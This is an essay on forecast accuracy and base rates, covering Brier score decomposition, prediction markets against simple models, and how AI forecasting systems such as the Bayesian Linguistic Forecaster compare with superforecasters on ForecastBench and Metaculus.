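Suppose the town gets a satellite feed that divides the 35% days equally into days with a 10% chance of rain and days with a 60% chance. A forecaster who uses both instruments will say 5%, 10% or 60%, and will have an average Brier score of about 0.106. More generally, Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that if one forecaster could imitate another's forecasts by discarding information from their own or adding randomness to them, the first has at least as much resolution as the second. This holds for any score that rewards forecasters for stating their true beliefs.

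If no obtainable evidence can split the 60% days into groups with different chances of rain, the remaining uncertainty is irreducible. The best forecast for those days is 60%, with an expected score of 0.24. A forecaster who says 100% because rain is more likely than not has a worse expected score of 0.40.

A perfect forecaster facing irreducible uncertainty reports how often the event happens in the narrowest class of cases its evidence can distinguish. For a forecast of rain, that number is still a base rate, but for a much narrower class than "all days". If the class has too few recorded cases to count, the forecaster has to estimate the frequency by partial pooling or from a theory of how rain forms. Which uncertainty is irreducible also depends on when the forecast is due, since a person who looks out of the window at noon has evidence that nobody had at breakfast.

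More skill can therefore make the classes finer, and the practical question is how much finer they can get.

### How far markets beat simple models

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

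For football, their crudest model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, which is how often home teams had won over 31 years. A slightly better one adjusted this base rate using each team's last 16 games:

chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate)/2

A home team that had won 75% of its games would have a 70.5% chance of beating visitors that had won 50%. The baseball model used the same method, with a base rate of 54% and each team's record over its last 162 games. For films, the crude model predicted the average revenue for every film, and the better one used the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film in the week before it opened.

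The table gives the typical error of each method.

| Forecast | Base rate or average | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the home team wins at football | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Football winning margin, in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Whether the home team wins at baseball | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Film revenue, natural logarithm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The markets were the most accurate or tied for most accurate every time, but they beat the simple models by only 3% on football margins and 6% on films. In Murphy's terms, the football base rate sets a variance of 0.244. The Las Vegas market's resolution was about 0.029, or 12% of that variance, and the simple model's was about 0.020, or 8%. Most of the uncertainty about who would win remained after thousands of gamblers had bet on the game.

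Goel and colleagues also asked 100 people each week on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate probabilities for that weekend's football games. They paid 3 cents per prediction, regardless of accuracy, and averaged the answers from people who said they were confident. Over one season, these averages separated likely from unlikely winners about as well as the Las Vegas market did. The averages had a slightly larger typical error, 0.47, because they were badly calibrated, a correctable problem.

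The markets' lead over the simple model remained small in the 37% of games in which a winning team played a losing one. The researchers checked these games because football leagues use rules such as salary caps to keep teams evenly matched, and markets might do better on unequal contests. The crude model's error rose to 15.1 points in these games, while the simple model's was 13.5 and the two markets' were 13.0 and 13.2.

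The remaining uncertainty may still be reducible, because everyone betting in a market could be missing the same thing. Goel and colleagues ruled out one simple possibility by showing that adjusting the market's forecast for which teams were playing didn't improve it. A forecaster who knew more about the players' injuries might still have done better.

### Is there room above the best human forecasters?

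Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that such events have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to that limit. They add that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. An AI system that beat people only by being better calibrated would not weaken their argument much, because the argument is about resolution.

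A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts this prediction among those that have already failed or soon will. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, is more cautious and calls it a great test case. By mid-2026 AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, and he expects another two years to show decisively whether they level off there.

In a follow-up, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best humans. He argues that the sports results make progress look smaller than it was. In predicting football margins, the market beat the simple model by 0.4 points, half of what the simple model gained by accounting for which teams were playing. Sport is also unusually hard to predict because leagues want close games.

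Alexander supports this with a comparison to Metaculus, a forecasting website with mostly geopolitical questions. The markets in the sports study beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the same forecaster by 0.13. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference comes from skill, because Alexander calls 50% the base rate, which is right only if half the events happen. If 20% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", for example, always answering 20% would account for 0.09 of the 0.13, and the professionals' skill for the other 0.04.

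He then makes three rough guesses, which he calls anchors, at how good the best possible AI forecaster would be. They use a scale based on Metaculus results, with 0 for the 2023 model GPT-4, 35 for professional superforecasters and about 100 for perfect foresight. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, gets 40 to 50. Each anchor takes a past improvement and assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by a similar amount:

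- In the sports and film study, markets improved slightly on simple models. Converting that gain to the Metaculus scale gives the best possible AI a score of 56.
- By its own generous accounting, Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters by about 15 points. Adding another 15 to its 50 gives 65.
- Chess programs can now beat the best humans after giving up material worth about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three, which he takes to be about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Replacing that gap with the one between Samotsvety and professional superforecasters, he gets about 85. (He doesn't show the calculation, and the figures from the previous anchor would give 95.)

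To show what these scores mean, Alexander imagines a prediction market dominated by very good human forecasters, where an event that will happen is priced at 50%. On average, AI systems with these scores would forecast 54%, 56% and 62%, so the best possible AI would move the market 4 to 12 points towards the truth.

Four points sounds like very little, but it is an average over forecasts that move in both directions. Suppose a well-calibrated AI says 64% on half of such questions and 36% on the rest. When an event happens, it will have said 64% about 64% of the time and 36% about 36% of the time, which averages 54%. For any calibrated forecaster facing accurate 50% prices, the average forecast for events that happen is:

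0.5 + 2 × resolution

Alexander's range of 54% to 62% therefore corresponds to a resolution of 0.02 to 0.06, which would lower the Brier score on these questions from 0.25 to between 0.23 and 0.19. The Las Vegas market's resolution on football games, measured from the base rate, was about 0.03.

Alexander guessed some of the reference points and used AI for part of the arithmetic, and he says the true gain could be completely different. The reference points also don't measure how much uncertainty is irreducible, because past improvements don't show how much evidence is left to find. Chess is a particularly doubtful guide because both players can see the whole board. A stronger chess program only needs to calculate better, but a forecaster may lack facts that no amount of calculation would supply.

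He is more convincing when he says that the limit must be somewhat above current performance, if only because the best human forecasters have bad days. He also thinks some questions have almost no irreducible uncertainty, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because someone who understood AI and economics well enough could work out the answer. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on laws and political decisions that nobody has made yet.

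### Chaos and distant forecasts

The weather shows why some evidence runs out. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow as a forecast looks further ahead, until they swamp it. If errors double at a steady rate, then:

useful range = doubling time × log₂(largest useful error / starting error)

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days and starts at a hundredth of the largest error at which the forecast is still useful. The forecast then stays useful for about 13 days. Making the initial measurements a hundred times more precise adds only another 13 days. To stay useful for 100 days, the forecast would need a starting error of about a quadrillionth of that limit. Real instruments cannot measure that precisely, so a forecaster that relied on them could not make such a forecast, however intelligent it was.

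Beyond that range, the best forecast for a particular day is close to the frequency for that place and time of year, but averages over longer periods can remain partly predictable. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, Siegert examined a weather model's forecasts of Europe's average summer temperature, made one to three months ahead, for 27 years. Their error was 0.14 on a measure like the Brier score but in degrees, compared with 0.22 for always giving the historical range of summers. A simple forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.18, because temperatures had been rising. Against this better baseline, the weather model's improvement was about half as large.

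Politics may be harder still to forecast, because people respond to one another. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out that governments adjust to each other's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Small accidents can also have very large effects, and nobody in 1880 could have had the evidence to forecast the effects of those that shaped the twentieth century. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes a thought experiment by Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who ask what that century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

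Sotala accepts that these limits are real but argues that this doesn't show humans are near them. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. This shows that most participants were well short of the limit, but not how far the superforecasters were from it.

### What forecasters add to a forecast they already have

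On many questions, a forecaster can start from a market price or a crowd's average forecast, which already reflects a good deal of skill. Two studies from 2026 tested what a forecaster can add to that starting point.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, used 4,974 yes-or-no questions, each with an outside forecast. These forecasts came from markets or crowds, except for 520 questions where most came from statistical models of past data. The researchers recalibrated the forecasts using earlier results, then asked four language models for their own probabilities without showing them the outside forecasts.

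| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Outside forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Best language model alone | 0.0946 |
| Outside forecast combined with the models | 0.0732 |

The best model's Brier score was 24.94% higher (worse) than the outside forecast's, but adding the models to the outside forecast lowered its score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval: 1.80% to 4.90%).

A worse forecaster can improve a better one if its disagreements tend to point in the right direction. Suppose a market says 60% on two equally common kinds of question, whose true rates are 70% and 50%. A model can tell them apart but exaggerates, saying 90% and 30%. The market's expected score is 0.24 and the model's is 0.27. Moving a third of the way from the market's forecast to the model's gives exactly 70% and 50%, which scores 0.23. In general, if d is the model's forecast minus the market's and e is the market's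 forecast minus the outcome, the best fraction to move is:

−(average of d × e)/(average of d²)

Tiwari and colleagues estimated such weights from questions that had already resolved, with partial pooling across sources. The models received about 20% of the weight where the fewest people had traded or forecast and about 3% where the most had. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. Showing the models the outside forecast beforehand roughly halved what they could add.

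These were fairly small open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, and they couldn't search for news. More capable systems with search might add more. The models also answered after the events had happened. The researchers chose questions dated after the models' training data but couldn't rule out leaks. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the improvement was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

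The other study, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), is a pseudonymous analysis of data from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with many of its questions. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested, nearly all of them AI systems, did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

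Forecasters in the test behind those figures saw the market price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but the benchmark measures them against the price on the due date. Where both prices are known, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so a forecaster who simply copied the price they were shown would also fall short of the benchmark's standard. For a fairer comparison, Dominus also measures the 273 entries on the public leaderboard against the older price. Of those entries, 204 (75%) scored no better than a forecaster who copied that price would have, although this count doesn't test whether the differences could be due to chance.

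An AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters both beat even the newer price before the correction. Dominus argues that they don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison group, though their result rests on only 57 questions. It is less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had scored so well on the same benchmark.

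ForecastBench also ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the older price. Their typical difficulty-adjusted Brier score was about 0.24 without the price, little better than always forecasting 50%, and about 0.10 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085, so on average the models' adjustments made the forecast worse.

Half of the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, so forecasters could add little on them. If an event has a 3% chance, even perfect foresight would improve on an accurate price's expected Brier score by only 0.03, compared with 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance. Forecasters did best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%.

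## How AI forecasting systems use base rates

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on the usual tests, so we can study how they use base rates in practice. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench and Metaculus tournaments.

### Where AI forecasters stand

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions, dataset questions and market questions. A program writes the dataset questions from records such as share prices, temperatures and counts of armed clashes. A typical one asks whether a figure will be higher next month than it is today. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about one-off events.

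In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

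"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested whether each system could be as accurate as superforecasters and got one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the other two companies. These values are too large to rule out equal accuracy, but a system slightly worse than superforecasters would often get the same result. The comparison on market questions also rests on very few superforecaster forecasts.

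AI systems' clearest lead over superforecasters is on dataset questions, where base rates help most. They matched superforecasters on these questions in May, and by July 17 AI submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks language models may have an advantage here because the work involves looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates.

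The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made them in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the argument. But the institute agrees that its comparison gets less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. ForecastBench also asks only yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the company's clients need probabilities for several outcomes or a range of values.

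On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup is a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants and only about fifty questions, so the result depends a lot on luck. A system from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring but had dropped to fortieth midway through the summer. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten at that point. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, writes in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that tournaments like these are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head competition.

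Metaculus has run stricter comparisons between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, using the same questions for both. The professionals scored higher in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of those leads could have been due to chance. In May 2026 they were still ahead of individual bots on the site's leaderboard. In the more recent *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judges that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

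We can't tell from any of these scores how a system arrived at its forecasts. Two systems could get the same score even if one looked up base rates for every question and the other relied on patterns it had learned in training.

### Do better systems use base rates more?

After its autumn 2025 bot tournament, Metaculus surveyed the bots' builders, and 39 replied. Among the prize winners, 40% of the top 15 said they calculated base rates explicitly and rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. The correlation between this practice and a winner's score was 0.38 (p = 0.032).

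Those percentages describe very few bots: six of the top 15 (40%) and probably one of the 14 in the bottom half (7%). If chance alone decided where these seven bots finished, at least six of them would land in the top 15 about 5% of the time. The survey also covered many other practices, so one or two of them would probably show a gap this large by chance.

The builders described their own work and may have disagreed about what counts as rigorous. Bots that calculated base rates may also have been more thorough in general. The top 15 spent about $1.40 on each question and the bottom half about $0.50. Score correlated more strongly with limiting how extreme a forecast could be (0.48) than with calculating base rates. About a third of the winners and none of the non-winners had their bots look up similar resolved questions, but among the winners this made little difference to the score.

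De Neufville gives a reason to think that base rates help. People often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long. He writes in Telling the Future that an AI system is so fast that it "can ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit historical base rates". He estimates that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's electoral board for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. He also says that these systems sometimes misapply probability, are sometimes too confident, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

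Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked FutureSearch's commercial forecasting system how likely the US rate of these infections was to halve by 2040. The system answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. No earlier project is much like this one, so the question has no obvious base rate. But the system's explanation relied on records for parts of the problem, including 50 years of failed attempts at a vaccine, the small and temporary fall in rhinovirus infections during the COVID lockdowns, and a trial in which germicidal ultraviolet light made no significant difference.

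Preseen's system gave an 8.8% chance that colds will halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the question won't resolve until 2040, and a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 7% was a good forecast.

### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Adding and removing base rates in the same system is a better way to test whether they help. Kevin Murphy (2026) did this in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* with the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), a program built around a language model, usually Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. He tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions from two dates in autumn 2025.

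BLF can begin with a prior. On market questions, Murphy gives the model the current market price. On dataset questions, he gives it the share of earlier questions of the same type that resolved "yes". These shares vary enormously:

| Subject of the question | Share resolved "yes" |
|---|---|
| New vaccines | 0% |
| Chess ratings rising by at least 1% | 1% |
| Any increase in armed conflict | 23% |
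| US economic statistics | 42% |
| Share prices | 58% |
| Swimming world records | 99% |

The model then works through up to ten steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as searching the web or fetching a table of past values, and rewrites a short record called the belief state. This record contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. Many other systems instead add each new search result to the text they have already collected.

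One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would label the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Here is how the forecast changed in one run:

| What the model had found | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Attempts to rename places usually fail, with a base rate under 1% | 5% |
| The US president had ordered the change, and Google Maps had made it | 65% |
| WorldAtlas uses fixed images, which take years to update | 28% |

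The site did not make the change in time. Under Bayes' rule, moving from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds by about 35, and moving from 65% to 28% divides them by about 5. The model never calculated these ratios. Despite the system's name, Murphy says that it is "not actually doing Bayesian inference in any technical sense", because the model just writes down a new probability at each step. In this run, the model started at 50% and then used the base rate as evidence. It also stopped at 5%, although the base rate it had noted was below 1%.

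BLF makes five separate runs for each question, because different searches can lead to very different answers. It converts each run's forecast to log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), averages them, and can then shrink the average towards the prior:

final log-odds = α × average of the runs + (1 − α) × prior log-odds

α = 5τ²/(5τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the spread between runs on that question, and τ is how far the right answers typically lie from the prior. Suppose the runs average 80%, the prior is 20% and τ is 1. If σ is 1, the final forecast is 72%. If the runs disagree more and σ is 3, the final forecast is 40%.

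Murphy used held-out questions to choose how much to shrink the forecasts. On ForecastBench the best amount was zero, even in runs where the model had not seen a price or a base rate. On a smaller set of 113 Metaculus questions, shrinking towards 50% helped. The ForecastBench result suggests that the averaged forecasts were already about as extreme as the evidence justified, not that ignoring base rates is a good idea. A forecaster that has already allowed for the base rate should not shrink again, because that would count the base rate twice.

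The last stage is calibration. A common method, called Platt scaling, multiplies every forecast's log-odds by a number a and adds a number b, choosing both to fit past outcomes. If a system is overconfident, a will be less than 1. With a at 0.5 and b at zero, for example, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%. But a forecast of 1% becomes 9%, which is a mistake on a question about chess ratings, where 1% was right. Murphy therefore adds a separate adjustment for each source of questions:

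calibrated log-odds = a × log-odds + b + adjustment for the source

A penalty keeps each adjustment near zero unless there is good evidence for it, which is a form of partial pooling.

### What happened when he removed each part

Murphy reports accuracy on the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. An earlier version of his paper gives the effect of taking away one part at a time:

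| Change to BLF | Change in Brier index |
|---|---|
| No web search | −4.6 |
| No belief state | −3.0 |
| One run instead of five | −1.2 |
| No calibration | −0.4 |
| No base rates supplied for dataset questions | about 0 |

The first three effects are statistically significant, but the calibration effect is not. In the revised paper, the belief state helps Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but not OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

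In the last row, BLF replaced the base rates with better ones, so the result isn't evidence that a capable system doesn't need base rates. Knowing that 42% of economic statistics go up is of little use to a system that can fetch the past values of the statistic in question. For one source, which consists largely of questions about temperatures, Murphy used a nearest-neighbour program instead of the language model, because the model handled seasonal patterns poorly. The program finds the most similar past cases and bases its forecast on what happened next. This is almost pure reference class forecasting, and it covers a fifth of the dataset questions.

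Base rates did much more harm to a model that couldn't check them. Murphy tested Gemini 3.1 Pro without search or tools, and it scored 59.8 on dataset questions. When he gave it the base rates, along with market prices for the market questions, its score on the dataset questions fell to 51.9, lower than the 58.3 it would have scored by submitting the base rates unchanged. Calibration by source raised the score to 56.9, still below 58.3.

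Copying is also hard for other systems to beat. The revised paper compares BLF with the forecasts Cassi had submitted to ForecastBench at the time, and with a baseline that uses no language model and submits the market price or the base rate for every question.

| Forecaster | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
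| Market prices and base rates only | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |

BLF beat the baseline overall by a statistically significant margin. Cassi, xAI's Grok 4.20 and a specialised model called Foresight-32B did not, although Grok did significantly better on the dataset questions. This fits Dominus's finding that few entrants improve on the price they start from. On market questions, BLF's lead of 2.3 points was not statistically significant, although the earlier version of the paper had reported a significant lead.

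All these results come from backtests, in which a system answers questions whose outcomes are already known. Murphy filtered out search results dated after each question, but a second language model judged that about 1.5% of the remaining results revealed later information. It checked 76 questions that had used web search and found at least one such result in 14 of them. BLF's advantage may be smaller on live questions, where there is no later information to leak.

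### Whether models combine priors with evidence correctly

Asking a model to use base rates takes much less work than building a system like BLF. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after its training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability. The others added an instruction, such as to think step by step, imagine a debate or start from the historical frequency of similar events.

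| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reason in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Think step by step | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

The base-rate prompts seem to have helped a little. An improvement of 0.011 is about 5% of the models' average Brier scores, which ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. But none of the improvements was statistically significant, and the last two prompts made forecasts significantly worse. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, and again found no prompt that reliably improved accuracy.

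Surprisingly, telling a model to follow Bayes' rule, the correct rule for updating, made it less accurate. This may be partly because the Bayesian prompt produced the boldest forecasts, which averaged 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control prompt. But boldness can't be the whole explanation, because thinking step by step also made forecasts about 4 points bolder without making them worse. The prompts supplied no news, so to update on evidence, a model had to rely on whatever it remembered and make up a likelihood ratio for it. If it then treated three overlapping facts as independent, each with a ratio of 2, it would multiply the odds by 8 when the right number might be 2 or 3.

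Metaculus saw something similar in two rounds of experiments in which a program searched for better prompts. Prompts with "Bayesian" in the title did significantly worse both times, though the samples were small. Murphy also tried a version of BLF that used explicit Bayesian updating, and it scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the version in which the model just writes down a new probability.

A model can also appear to use base rates well when it doesn't. Murphy cites a 2024 study by Pratt and colleagues, who found that prompts based on superforecasters' methods didn't improve Google's PaLM 2. They attributed the model's apparent accuracy to a tendency to answer "no", which happened to match the low base rate of the events. A model can easily get a decent score this way on a set like Murphy's 113 Metaculus questions, of which only 22% resolved "yes".

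Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave models news articles about the questions and found that this sometimes made their forecasts worse, because the models put too much weight on rumours and on the latest events. A rumour deserves little weight if similar rumours often circulate when the event doesn't happen. If rumours come before 60% of the mergers that go ahead and also surround 30% of the possible mergers that never happen, the likelihood ratio is 2, so a rumour should raise a 10% forecast only to about 18%. A model that raises the forecast to 60% is using a likelihood ratio of 13.5.

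The correct update to a forecast is usually hard to determine. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) avoided this problem by using an artificial task. A model recommended flights to a simulated customer over several rounds and had to learn from the customer's choices whether, for instance, price mattered more than the number of stops. A program that applied Bayes' rule improved steadily, while the language models improved little after the first round.

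The researchers then trained small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses. These models became much better at updating, including on hotel and shopping tasks they had not trained on. Imitating the program worked better than training on the right answers, even though the program often guessed wrong in the early rounds. This is probably because the evidence in an early round can't reveal the right answer, so a model trained on that answer learns to be too sure.

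The evidence suggests that language models, at least up to those in these studies, are unreliable at combining a stated prior with evidence in a single step. They do better when they can search, when several runs are averaged, and when they have data on their past errors. Most of the weakest results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well have improved. But a system can be well calibrated overall and still make poor individual updates, if its errors in one direction cancel its errors in the other. For example, BLF got the Gulf of America question roughly right after its forecast jumped from 5% to 65% and then fell to 28%.

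### Questions unlike the ones in the tests

The forecasts that people most want are often unlike anything on ForecastBench. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's own movement is putting money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, though he admitted that it looks bad to reject their forecasts the first time they conflict with his views.

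AI forecasting systems' success at predicting next year's elections arguably doesn't establish that they can predict unprecedented treaties. But that doesn't make such a treaty more likely. If the systems' record doesn't apply, their forecasts could be too high as easily as too low, so there must be a separate reason to raise them.

The two systems' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they probably rely on similar language models and the same news. Outcomes also won't soon show which forecast is more accurate. If we watched a set of equally unlikely treaties and none of them happened, it would take about 190 of them to favour the 1% forecast over the 2.2% forecast by ten to one.

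The usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting slightly may already have failed for forecasts about AI itself. Scott Alexander claims in Astral Codex Ten that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open mathematical questions, by the end of the year. Alexander suggests that the usual method may work worse in this field than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more data and computing power.

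Some experts have suggested that forecasters' underestimates of AI progress might just be bad luck. Events with a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, and forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together. If twenty forecasts all depend on how fast AI improves in general, then twenty failures may be closer to one piece of bad luck than to twenty. That is a reasonable defence of a single bad year, but it is harder to accept if the forecasters repeated the same error after several chances to learn from it, because they could have taken a base rate from their earlier underestimates.

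Telling a system to adopt a different prior doesn't seem to solve the problem. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that an AI forecaster instructed to assume fast AI progress would raise its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what the assumption implies for each one. A forecaster that handled priors properly would raise some estimates, lower others and leave many unchanged.

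AI systems have similar difficulties with conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins an election. The institute tested them on such questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new benchmark. They think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but they wouldn't guess how it compares with an average smart person.

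Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell a decision maker what effect an event would have. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. If it is weak, the opposition has a 70% chance of winning, and the economy has a 60% chance of being weak a year later, whoever wins. If it is strong, those chances are 30% and 20%. The correct probability of a weak economy a year later is then 48% if the opposition wins and 32% if it loses, although the election result has no effect on the economy. Past frequencies have the same flaw, because weak economies will have followed opposition victories more often than defeats.

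A forecaster can correct for this by comparing cases in which the economy started out the same. Ten such conditions produce far more combinations than a person could forecast, but an AI system could cover them at moderate expense. Alexander says at least one company already does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on including every condition that matters, and a system could easily miss one.

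Checking a causal forecast is difficult because we see only one version of history. The Forecasting Research Institute gets around this by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play it forward as many times as they like. The resulting frequencies come from cases that started out identical, which is a better reference class than history provides. The researchers can then compare a system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with the results of the replays. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but they hope that the gaps between the three kinds of forecast will be similar in both.

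Long-range forecasts present a more basic problem, because checking them can take fifty years. The ideal test would ask an AI system trained without any information about recent history to forecast events that have since happened. Talkie, a model trained only on material up to 1930, comes close, but Murphy considers it too small and too poor at reasoning to forecast reliably.
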